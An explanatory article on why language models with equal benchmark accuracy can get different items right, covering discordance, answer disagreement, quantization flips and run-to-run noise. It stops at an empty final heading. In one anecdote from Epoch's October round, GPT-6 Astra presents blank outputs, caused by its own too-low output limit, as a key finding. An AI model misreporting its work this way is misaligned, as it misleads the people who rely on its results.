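# Why language models with equal benchmark accuracy can get different questions right, and how to detect it

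## What an accuracy score records and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that people use to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Most benchmarks come with an answer key, and a program marks the model's answers right or wrong against it. Accuracy is the share of items the model answers correctly, so 700 right answers out of 1,000 is 70%. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by them. The percentage doesn't show which 700 items the model got right, so two models can both score 70% while succeeding on quite different questions.

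In a November 2026 comparison, the research group Epoch AI had six models attempt tasks from its own staff's work, and people graded the results by hand. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). They included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The two roughly tie on that index, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, rated them level. But we can't tell from the tie whether they fell short on the same tasks.

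The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's overview. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models that took several of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, on a scale Epoch AI set by fixing the older models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The case for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order and 0 that the two orders are unrelated. That correlation is high, but the order of two models can still differ between benchmarks. For the previous pair of models, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on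 software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, while on software engineering alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 167.

All of these comparisons are across different tasks. Two models may score equally on a set of benchmarks but differ on one kind of work because it requires other skills. This is a reason to look beyond the overall score, but it isn't evidence that models with equal scores on a single benchmark get different items right.

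Epoch's October round comes closer, because two models tied on the same tasks under the same grading. The round consisted of 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the share of lines on a grading checklist that a model's work satisfied, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The same report describes very different failures by the two models. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's house style and produced a cluttered chart, despite having plenty of examples to follow. These two anecdotes do not establish that the models lost points on different lines of the checklist, which would require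 both models' marks on every line.

### From a model's answers to one number

Item-level results record whether a model answered each benchmark item correctly. In a typical evaluation, the tester puts an item into a prompt (the text the model receives) and the model writes its answer. A program then picks out the chosen option, compares it with the key, and enters a one or a zero. Accuracy is the average of these ones and zeros, so every benchmark run produces item-level results. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), evaluators routinely throw them away once they have the total. To change this, the paper comes with an archive, OpenEval, which holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

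A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the software picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, the same model can answer the same item differently on a second run, so part of any difference between two models could be due to chance. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs should give the same output.

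In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers under fixed prompts and deterministic decoding, and concluded that the differences were systematic, not random noise. This inference is a little hasty, because greedy decoding repeats the same choice even when a model gives two options nearly equal probability. A perfectly repeatable answer can therefore depend on a tiny difference in probability.

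Their comparison used two benchmarks that will come up again:

- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to an older general-knowledge test, MMLU. It has 12,032 multiple-choice items in 14 disciplines, mostly with ten answer options, which puts blind guessing at about 10%.
- GPQA has 448 items in the version Yang and Wang used, all of them expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. With four options per item, blind guessing earns about 25%.

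One percentage point is about 120 items on MMLU-Pro but four or five on GPQA, which is a much smaller benchmark.

Many leaderboards rely on far less data. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) rank models on 21 programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails, with 63 runs per model. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place, each with 58 successful runs. They differed in speed and in price, with all the runs costing $75 for Fable 5.1 and $120 for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. If every task had three runs, the one task it never solved accounts for three of its five failures. We can't tell from the equal scores whether Opus 5 also failed on that task or only on others.

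### Two models on ten items

In this invented example, models A and B answer the same ten multiple-choice questions. The letters in the table are answer options.

| Item | Key | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | D | both right |
| 2 | H | H | H | both right |
| 3 | C | C | C | both right |
| 4 | F | F | F | both right |
| 5 | J | J | J | both right |
| 6 | E | E | G | only A |
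| 7 | C | C | H | only A |
| 8 | G | D | G | only B |
| 9 | I | F | I | only B |
| 10 | D | H | E | both wrong |

Each model gets seven right. Counting the last column gives a two-by-two table, the basic object for comparing any two models on the same items:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 5 (both right) | 2 (only A) | 7 |
| A wrong | 2 (only B) | 1 (both wrong) | 3 |
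| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

A leaderboard prints the two sevens from the margins. The four cells in the middle are what it leaves out.

Model A's correct answers are the items both got right plus the items only A got right. Model B's are the items both got right plus the items only B got right. Subtract one from the other and the shared part cancels:

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = "only A" − "only B"

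(with every cell expressed as a share of all items). If the accuracies are equal, the left side is zero and the two cells must be the same size. The equation has nothing to say about what that size is. Here it is two items each, but two models at seven out of ten could fill the table in any of four ways:

| Both right | Only A | Only B | Both wrong | Items that exactly one model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
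| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The discordance between the two models is the last column divided by the total number of items. It is 40% in the worked example. In the first row, the models have the same mark on every item, and in the last row, they never fail the same item. A leaderboard would show the same tie in all four rows.

### How far two models can differ at a given accuracy

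The pattern holds for any number of items and any pair of accuracies. Write pA and pB for the two accuracies and r for the share of items both models get right. Then "only A" is pA − r, "only B" is pB − r, and

discordance = pA + pB − 2r

So once the accuracies are known, everything depends on the overlap r, and the limits on r turn into limits on discordance.

The overlap r is largest when the stronger model correctly answers every question that the weaker model gets right. Then r equals the smaller of the two accuracies, and the discordance is |pA − pB|, its lowest possible value for those accuracies.

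At the other end, the overlap is smallest when the two sets of correct answers avoid each other as far as they can. If pA and pB add up to 100% or less, they can avoid each other completely, r is zero and the discordance is pA + pB. If they add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable, since there are not enough items to go round. The overlap is then at least pA + pB − 1, and putting that into the formula gives a discordance of 2 − pA − pB. Both cases fit into one line:

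|pA − pB| ≤ discordance ≤ the smaller of pA + pB and 2 − pA − pB

If two models both score 70%, the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right (the discordance) can be anywhere from 0 to 60%. On MMLU-Pro, each model could solve about 3,600 questions that the other fails, and both would still score 70%.

Between these extremes there is a natural reference point, the discordance that would arise if the errors of the two models had nothing to do with each other. A is right and B wrong on 0.7 × 0.3 of the items, B is right and A wrong on another 0.3 × 0.7, and together that makes 42%. The same calculation at other levels of accuracy:

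| Accuracy of both models | Smallest discordance | With independent errors | Largest discordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 0% | 42% | 60% |
| 90% | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| 94% | 0% | 11.3% | 12% |

As accuracy rises, two models' results must overlap more. At 90%, each model fails one item in ten, so the discordance can't exceed 20% even if they never fail the same item. The last row shows a current case, GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA on which Anthropic's mid-2026 models reached 94%. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company considers the test saturated. Two models at that level would both be right or both be wrong on at least 88% of the items, however little they had in common. Low discordance there follows mostly from the high accuracy, so it is poor evidence that the models fail on the same things.

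Raw discordance is a poor measure for comparing pairs of models at different accuracy levels, because it varies with accuracy even when the models' errors are unrelated. Suppose two models at 90% have a discordance of 18%, and two models at 70% have a discordance of 42%. In the first pair, model A fails 10% of the items, and model B gets nine tenths of those right, the same rate as on the other items. Knowing that A failed an item therefore doesn't help predict whether B fails it too, and the same is true of the pair at 70%. A fair comparison needs to correct for the overlap that accuracy alone produces.

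If two models each score 70% and their errors are independent across the whole benchmark, we expect exactly one of them to be right on 42% of items. This figure is not a forecast for real models, because some items are easy for nearly every model and others are hard for nearly every model, which makes their results more alike. Suppose each model gets 95% of the items right in an easy half of the benchmark and 45% in a hard half, for an average of 70%. Even if their errors are unrelated within each half, we expect exactly one model to be right on 9.5% of the easy items and 49.5% of the hard ones, or 29.5% overall.

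### Different answers and different marks

Item 10 in the example is one that both models got wrong, A with option H and B with option E. For discordance this item does not count, since the two marks are the same. The answers, though, are different. Answer disagreement, the share of items on which two models give different answers, takes it in. On items with a single correct option the two measures have a simple relation:

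answer disagreement = discordance + the share of items that both get wrong in different ways

In the example that is 40% plus 10%, or 50%.

Answer disagreement and discordance can differ widely. Two models that each score 70% might fail the same three items out of ten but pick different wrong options each time. Their answer disagreement is then 30%, but their discordance is zero because they get the same items right. Using the second model to check the first would yield no additional correct answers, although the disagreement would flag the doubtful items.

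Published figures may measure either answer disagreement or discordance, so readers have to check which. Yang and Wang measure answer disagreement by counting the items on which two models give different answers. Yet they summarize their finding as models that get seven out of ten right differing in which seven, which is a claim about discordance. Answer disagreement sets an upper limit on discordance, but it sets a lower limit above zero only when it exceeds the models' error rate. If two models with 70% accuracy give different answers on 30% of items, discordance can be anywhere from zero to 30%. If they give different answers on 50% of items, at most 10% of items can be ones that both models get wrong with different answers, so discordance must be at least 40%.

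The number of options also affects how often two models that both fail an item give different answers. If each picks a wrong option at random, they differ eight times out of nine on a ten-option item and two times out of three on a four-option item. Real wrong answers are hardly random, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the format of MMLU-Pro still leaves more room for this kind of disagreement than that of GPQA. On programming tasks, the grader runs the model's code and records a pass or a fail. Discordance is the measure to use for these tasks, because two programs nearly always differ in their text and a count of different answers would mean little.

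### Nested and crossing results

So far the two models have had the same score. When one is stronger, the question is whether the weaker one correctly answers any questions that the stronger one gets wrong.

Suppose that on a ten-item test the stronger model solves items 1 to 8 and the weaker model solves items 1 to 6. The results are nested because the stronger model solves every item the weaker one solves. The "only weaker" cell is empty, so the discordance is 20%, the same as the gap between the scores.

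Now let the weaker model solve numbers 1 to 5 and number 9. Its accuracy is still 60%. But three items now belong to the stronger model alone and one to the weaker model alone, and the discordance is 40%. These results are crossing, because each model solves something that the other fails. In general

discordance = accuracy gap + 2 × "only weaker"

Suppose the stronger model's lead stays the same. Each additional item that only the weaker model gets right must then be matched by another that only the stronger model gets right, so the number of items that exactly one model gets right rises by two.

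The difference matters to someone with access to both models. If the results are nested, the two models together solve eight items, and the weaker one is worth running only if it is cheaper or faster. If the results cross, they solve nine between them, but getting all nine right requires knowing which model to trust on each item. When two models have equal scores, one can't solve everything the other does and more. Either they solve exactly the same items or their results cross, with each model solving the same number of items that the other misses.

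If a weaker model gets a question right and a stronger model gets it wrong in a single run, that is only weak evidence about how the two compare on that question. The stronger model may solve question 9, for example, on four attempts out of five and have missed it in that run.

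## How often models with similar scores give different answers

In their February 2026 paper *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang measured the answer disagreement between pairs of models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

The study required models' answers to individual questions, not just their total scores, and it used answers that others had already collected. The MMLU-Pro answers came from the benchmark's makers. The GPQA answers came from HELM, an open-source framework that Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) built for testing many models in the same way. HELM's web interface lets people read individual prompts and responses, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

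The testing company Vals AI follows the MMLU-Pro creators' method, and its *MMLU Pro* (2026) gives the full prompt. The prompt contains five solved questions and instructions to think step by step and finish with "The answer is" and a letter. A program then searches the response for that phrase and extracts the letter.

Yang and Wang used answers that models gave under fixed prompts and deterministic decoding. They calculated the answer disagreement for every pair of models and marked the pairs with comparable accuracy. They also looked separately at models that scored above 60%.

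| Pairs of models | Answer disagreement on MMLU-Pro | Answer disagreement on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 16–76% | 17–70% |
| Pairs with comparable accuracy | 16–66% | 17–65% |
| Models above 60% accuracy | 16–38% | 17–32% |

In the bottom row, even the most similar pair of models on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to about 1,900 questions, and the least similar pair to about 4,600. On GPQA, the corresponding numbers are 76 and 143. These are only the extremes, so we can't tell from them how often a typical pair differs.

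Comparing only pairs with similar accuracy barely narrows the ranges. The highest disagreement rate falls from 76% to 66% on MMLU-Pro and from 70% to 65% on GPQA. Comparing only strong models lowers it to 38% on MMLU-Pro and 32% on GPQA. Disagreement seems to depend more on how accurate the two models are than on how close their scores are.

Weak models can tie and still disagree so much because guesses often differ. On ten-option questions, two models that guess at random both score about 10%, and their answers differ 90% of the time. They choose different wrong answers on 72% of questions, and exactly one is right on 18%. On four-option questions like those in GPQA, they would differ 75% of the time, which is not far above the 65% that Yang and Wang found for the least similar comparable pair.

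The 66% disagreement on MMLU-Pro must also come from a pair in which at least one model scores 60% or lower, because pairs in which both models score above 60% disagree on no more than 38% of questions. The bottom row is the relevant one for anyone choosing between two good models.

### What Yang and Wang infer

Yang and Wang conclude that models with similar scores are not interchangeable. Two models may each get seven out of ten questions right but differ in which seven. A researcher's choice of language model for labeling data can therefore affect the results, even if the candidates have the same benchmark score. Yang and Wang call this choice a hidden variable because readers would normally see only that the model was a good one. They support their conclusion by repeating published studies with different models.

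The argument builds on an older idea, underspecification, described by D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting values. The models scored about the same on the held-out test data, but their scores differed on data unlike their training data, such as eye scans from a type of camera that the training set didn't include.

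Underspecification explains how models with equal test accuracy can behave differently, but it applies only loosely to language models from different companies. Those models differ in training data, size and design as well as seed, so their different behaviour is less surprising. The comparison is also loose because the differences Yang and Wang measured appear on the test itself, without any new data.

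### How much of the disagreement concerns right and wrong

The claim about "which seven" concerns discordance, but the figures above also include questions that both models get wrong in different ways.

To see how much this matters, take two invented models that each get 650 of 1,000 ten-option questions right and give different answers to 380 of them. The answer disagreement is 38%, the highest figure for strong models on MMLU-Pro. The discordance depends on what happens when both models fail the same question:

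| Wrong options when both fail | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong, differently | Both wrong, same answer | Discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always different | 620 | 30 | 30 | 320 | 0 | 6% |
| Picked at random | 588 | 62 | 62 | 256 | 32 | 12.4% |
| The same half the time | 513 | 137 | 137 | 106 | 107 | 27.4% |
| Always the same | 460 | 190 | 190 | 0 | 160 | 38% |

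All four rows have the same accuracies and the same answer disagreement, but discordance is more than six times as high in the last row as in the first. If we could always pick the better of the two answers, the pair would solve 68% of the questions in the first row and 84% in the last.

In the table, discordance also rises as the two models give the same wrong answer more often. The total number of different answers is fixed at 380, so when fewer of them fall on questions that both models miss, more fall on questions that only one model gets right.

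For two equally accurate models, the lower limit that answer disagreement sets on discordance has a simple formula:

discordance ≥ 2 × (answer disagreement − error rate)

If two models give different answers on 38% of questions, their discordance must be at least 16% when both are 70% accurate, and at least 26% when both are 75% accurate. At 62% accuracy, the minimum is zero. If their answers differ on 16% of questions, the low end of the published range for strong models, the minimum is zero at any accuracy up to 84%. Two strong models could therefore disagree at a rate within this range and still fail exactly the same questions.

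It would be odd, though, for the two models to differ only on questions they both get wrong. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models that fail the same question will probably share a wrong answer more often than chance would produce. If so, the pair in the table has a discordance above 12.4%. The inference about "which seven" is then right for that pair, but the discordance could be as little as a third of the headline 38%. This argument doesn't give a minimum for pairs near 16%.

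If we also knew how often the two models in each pair choose the same wrong option when both fail, we could work out how many questions only one of them got right. Anyone with the item-level results can count these shared errors, though it would be simpler to count the questions that only one model got right.

The hidden-variable claim is better supported because it doesn't depend on discordance. A researcher who asks a model to sort news reports into categories uses those categories as data. If one model wrongly files a report under "economy" and another wrongly files it under "sport", the two datasets differ even though both models failed. Answer disagreement is the right measure here. How much the disagreement changes a study's conclusions depends on which items the models label differently.

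Differences in accuracy also add to the disagreement among the strong models, which don't all have comparable scores. The makers' project page, *MMLU Pro*, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 76.1% and GPT-4 Turbo at 63.7%, so one model must be right and the other wrong on at least 12.4% of the questions. This matters less for comparable pairs, because a gap of two or three points accounts for such a difference on only two or three percent of questions.

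Some of the disagreement may come from the marking software. If a model ends its response with "I'd go with C", a program that searches for "The answer is (C)" will miss its choice. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares HELM's marks with those from a second testing pipeline, item by item. The two agree closely on some benchmarks, including the maths problems in GSM8K. On others they often differ on whether a model got an item right, and on some benchmarks one pipeline marks more leniently. In Yang and Wang's study, the models in each pair went through the same pipeline, which should remove much of this problem, but some of it would remain if the software recognises one model's answers more reliably than the other's because of how they are phrased.

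### How old the models are

Only five of the leading models on *MMLU-Pro*'s 2024 list score above 60%: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the highest), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Five models make ten pairs, so if Yang and Wang's strong group on MMLU-Pro came only from this list, the range from 16% to 38% is based on ten comparisons.

HELM's models may be somewhat newer. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) lists GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Llama 4 models among the strong performers on HELM's general leaderboard in September 2025. These models are also well behind those of late 2026.

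Vals AI tested both generations on MMLU-Pro with the same prompt method, which makes its scores a better guide to the change than a comparison across testers:

| Model | Makers' score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 91.6% |
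| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 92.4% |

Scores for models of the same name differ by up to six points between the two columns, partly because companies update models without renaming them. Vals AI also averages the 14 subject scores, so small subjects count as much as large ones. Neither effect is nearly as large as the gap between the generations of models. Of the 138 entries on Vals AI's list, 135 score above 60%, the threshold for a strong model in Yang and Wang's study. In September 2026, Vals AI listed the benchmark as saturated and no longer ran it on new models.

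At these scores, models can no longer disagree as often as Yang and Wang found. When a question has one correct option, two models can give different answers only if at least one of them is wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 is wrong on 7.6% of MMLU-Pro and Claude Opus 5 on 8.4%, so their answers can differ on at most 16% of it, the lowest maximum for any pair in the study. They could differ on as little as about 0.8% if they share nearly all their wrong answers.

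Results on GPQA are similar, although the recent scores are for GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions according to CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks*. Yang and Wang used the 448-question set, so the scores aren't directly comparable. AI Stats lists early 2026 Diamond scores of 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 92.8% for GPT-5.4. Those two models can differ on at most 13% of the questions, or about 25.

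Yang and Wang acknowledge that they studied models from one point in time, and they suggest tracking how disagreement changes as models improve. Disagreement may fall by more than the rise in accuracy would explain. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that, on a measure that adjusts for accuracy, models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

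### Other measurements

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the study or a reply to it. The closest work counts something slightly different or uses another kind of task.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts right and wrong answers from twelve models on 406 items about Indian financial regulation. All twelve models got 143 of the items right and 5 others wrong, so those 148 items, or 36.5% of the benchmark, don't distinguish between any two of them.

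The paper also counts how many pairs of models each of the other items separates. If k of the twelve models get an item right, the item separates k × (12 − k) of the 66 pairs. That is 11 pairs if one model differs from the others, and 36 if the models split evenly. One group of 134 items accounts for 68.9% of these separations.

These figures put the average discordance roughly between 16% and 26%. Each of the 134 items can separate at most 36 pairs of models, so together they produce at most 4,824 separations. Since they account for 68.9% of all separations, the total is at most about 7,000. With 66 pairs and 406 items, there are 26,796 chances for two models to get different marks, so the average discordance is at most about 26%. For the lower limit, at least 124 of the other items separate some pair, and each of those separates at least 11. Their separations number at least 1,364 and make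 up no more than the remaining 31.1% of the total. The total is therefore at least about 4,390, which gives an average discordance of at least about 16%.

An average pair of these models gets different marks on between 16% and 26% of the items. This range covers all pairs, including those with very different scores, so part of the discordance reflects some models being better than others. It still shows that discordance can be substantial even without counting items where both models are wrong but give different answers.

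*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026), a study from the fact-checking company Lenz, tested newer models but had no answer key. It asked five leading models to rate 1,000 claims submitted by real users as true, mostly true, misleading or false. The models gave differing verdicts on 67% of the claims.

That figure isn't comparable with the ones from Yang and Wang, because five models are far less likely to all agree than two. When the five aren't unanimous, at least four of their ten pairs disagree, as happens when a single model dissents, and at most nine do, because there are only four possible verdicts. The average disagreement between two models was therefore between 27% and 60%. Even 27% is more often than today's leading models could disagree on MMLU-Pro, but "true" against "mostly true" counts as a disagreement here, and people may be more likely to submit claims that are hard to judge.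 Without an answer key, we also can't tell how often one of two disagreeing models was right.

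## How answers change while accuracy stays level

Two models from different companies differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why they answer a question differently. Comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself is simpler, because both come from the same training run. The copy has the same weights, the billions of numbers set in training, but stores each one less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Engineers call this quantization and use it to save memory and time.

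### A model and its compressed copy

Developers usually check a compressed model by comparing its benchmark score with the original's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, also compared the individual answers. They counted flips, which are items that the original gets right and the compressed copy gets wrong, or the reverse. The share of all items that flip is the discordance between the two models. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of the original, while up to 13.6% of the items flipped.

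The 13.6% comes from a copy of Llama 2 7B that also lost 2.4 points on MMLU. But an 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% on the GSM8K maths problems, the same as the original, and 12.4% of its 1,319 answers still flipped, 82 from right to wrong and 82 from wrong to right.

Answer disagreement can be considerably higher than the share of flips. A 4-bit copy of Llama 2 13B changed its answer on 10.0% of MMLU items, but flips made up only 6.5% of items.

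Models newer than Llama 2 behave the same way. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) compressed Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that Cloudflare built to choose among fixed options. On 31,275 public questions, a 4-bit copy answered six fewer correctly than the original. It missed 436 questions that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered 430 that the original had missed.

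### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

One would expect compression to lose more right answers than it gains. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance by the margin, the difference in probability between the model's most probable option and the next one. Suppose a model gives option C a 41% probability and option D 39%. Rounding the weights changes these probabilities slightly, and D overtakes C if C loses just over one percentage point and D gains the same amount. If C has 90% and D has 4%, changes of that size leave C ahead.

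Margins are smaller when the model is wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, they average 76 percentage points on right answers and 43 on wrong ones, so compression changes a larger share of the wrong answers. Compressing Llama 2 13B to 4 bits changed 6.1% of its right answers and 14.4% of its wrong ones.

We can check whether this is enough to keep accuracy level. The original Llama 2 13B was right on 53.5% of the items, and losing 6.1% of those costs 3.3% of all items. It was wrong on 46.5%, and changing 14.4% of those affects 6.7% of all items. If a third of the changed answers had landed on the right option, the copy would have gained 2.2% and its accuracy would have fallen by a full point. It actually fell by 0.14 points, because nearly half of the changed wrong answers became right. The same calculation for this copy and three others, with every figure a percentage of all MMLU items:

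| Copy | Right answers lost | Wrong answers changed | Gains if a third became right | Actual gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 4-bit | 6.1 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, 4-bit | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Yi 34B, 8-bit | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Across the 23 copies for which the published figures allow this calculation, between 43% and 65% of the wrong answers that changed became right. The cancellation depends on these odds being better than one in three, though Dutta and colleagues call them only slightly better. When a model is narrowly wrong, the right option is often its second choice.

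Suppose the right option and the strongest wrong option are almost tied on 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, with the right option ahead on 50 and behind on the other 50. If compressing the model reverses the order on a fifth of each group, the compressed copy loses ten correct answers and gains ten. Accuracy stays the same, but 2% of the items have flipped. This holds however many of the other 900 items the model gets right.

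A stronger disturbance also changes answers on items with wider margins. A good model gets most of those items right, so changes from right to wrong should begin to outnumber changes from wrong to right. This fits the results for bitsandbytes quantization, where 8-bit copies lost at most 0.55 points on MMLU and 4-bit copies lost between 0.8 and 2.1.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested the mechanism on a much larger scale, with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and checked at every position whether both assigned the highest probability to the same next token. The rates of disagreement don't carry over directly to benchmark accuracy, because the test compared single tokens rather than benchmark answers.

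The share of changed tokens closely followed the total variation, which is how much probability moved between tokens. If the original gives three tokens 50%, 45% and 5%, and the copy gives them 46%, 49% and 5%, then four percentage points have moved and the total variation is 4%. The share of changed tokens divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so compression that moves 4% of the probability on average changes roughly 4% of the tokens. At positions with small margins, compression lowered the margin about as often as it raised it (50.4% of the time in the median copy), and the cancellation argument depends on this symmetry.

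The ratio doesn't hold for every kind of compression. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Khan and Tiwari compressed a much smaller model, which also chooses among fixed options, and found that total variation tracked the flips when they rounded its weights but not when they deleted layers. The margin still predicted well which items would change. Across pairs of one item that flipped under 4-bit rounding and one that didn't, the flipped item had the smaller margin 91% of the time.

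Their flip rates also depended heavily on the questions. The 4-bit copy changed 4.3% of its decisions on items resembling its training data and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. The model's accuracy was near chance on the benchmark questions, so there were presumably many near-ties between its answer choices.

### Two runs of the same model

Even without compression, the random choice of tokens can change a model's answers from one run to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works out how much this matters. (This is Sida Wang of Meta, not the Wang of Yang and Wang.)

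Let a be the chance that model A gets a particular item right in one run. The model's accuracy p is the average of a over all items. If a right answer counts as one and a wrong answer as zero, the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, gives

p(1 − p) = variance of a across items + average of a(1 − a)

The left side is the total variance of the marks. On the right, the variance of a is large when some items are much easier for the model than others. This term produces data noise because another set of items would contain a different mix of easy and hard ones. The average of a(1 − a) is large when the model is unpredictable on individual items, and it produces prediction noise.

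Suppose two models both have an expected accuracy of 70%. The first always solves the same 70% of the items, so its marks never change between runs. The second has a 70% chance of solving each item, so its marks change on 42% of the items, on average, between two runs. The total variance of the marks is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models, but it comes entirely from differences between items in the first and entirely from differences between runs in the second.

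Real models lie between these extremes. Wang found that a model's success rates across benchmark items are close to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. For a model with 70% accuracy (p = 0.7), about 43% of items would have a success rate above 90%, about 8% would have a rate below 10%, and the other 49% would fall in between.

The variance of a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution is p(1 − p)/2, which is half the total variance, so the variance between items and the average variance within items are both 0.105. If the model solves an item with probability a, two runs get different marks on it with probability 2a(1 − a). Averaged over the items, this self-disagreement is 2 × 0.105, or 21%. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the second run would fail about 105 that the first run solved and solve about 105 that the first run failed.

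In general, the self-disagreement under this distribution is p(1 − p), half the discordance that unrelated errors would produce:

| Accuracy | Two runs of one model, Beta distribution | Two models with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 21% | 42% |
| 90% | 9% | 18% |
| 94% | 5.6% | 11.3% |

### How different models compare with reruns

Wang also compared different models with each other, using item-level results for more than 100,000 pairs. The all-pairs method takes every pair of models with reasonably close scores on a benchmark and subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each item. The result is 1, −1 or 0, and its variance over the items is

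Var[A − B] = discordance − (accuracy gap)²

For two models with equal accuracy, the variance equals the discordance. On most benchmarks, it was close to p(1 − p) for any two models Wang compared. Two different models with 70% accuracy therefore typically get different marks on about 21% of the items, the same share as two runs of a single model under the Beta distribution.

Models with equal scores may differ by more than chance even when their total discordance matches the Beta calculation's prediction. The calculation assumes that both models have the same success rate on every item, but a pair with less randomness and more real difference could reach the same total. To distinguish randomness from real difference, Wang used benchmarks with several runs per item.

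Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang found that data noise typically contributed less than half as much as prediction noise to the standard error of the difference between two models. Variance is the square of standard error, so the data variance was less than a quarter of the prediction variance and less than a fifth of the total. If two equally accurate models differ on 21% of such problems, about four percentage points or less of that difference would remain after averaging over many runs. Wang attributes the smaller data noise to today's models being trained on similar data with similar methods, so that the same items are hard for them.

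One exception is that when models score near the level of blind guessing on tests such as MMLU, their discordance is closer to what unrelated errors would give. Another is that some models are much more consistent than the Beta distribution predicts, as seems to happen on MMLU-Pro. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) reports MMLU-Pro scores for four open models, with standard errors from repeated random runs. If the standard errors reflect the spread of each item's average mark, we can use them to calculate each model's self-disagreement.

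Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.4% on 12,187 items, with a standard error of 0.40 points. The total variance is 0.634 × 0.366 = 0.232. Squaring the standard error and multiplying by the number of items gives 0.195, the variance due to differences between items. The remaining 0.037 is prediction noise. Self-disagreement is twice that, or about 7%.

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Estimated self-disagreement | Beta prediction |
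|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.4% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.0% | 18% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.1% | 13% | 25% |
| Ministral 8B | 36.3% | 26% | 23% |

These estimates are rough because the published standard errors have only two digits, but they differ too much for accuracy alone to predict a model's consistency. Wang had noticed that the Llama models were unusually consistent and suspected faulty settings in the software that ran them.

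### Separating chance from lasting differences

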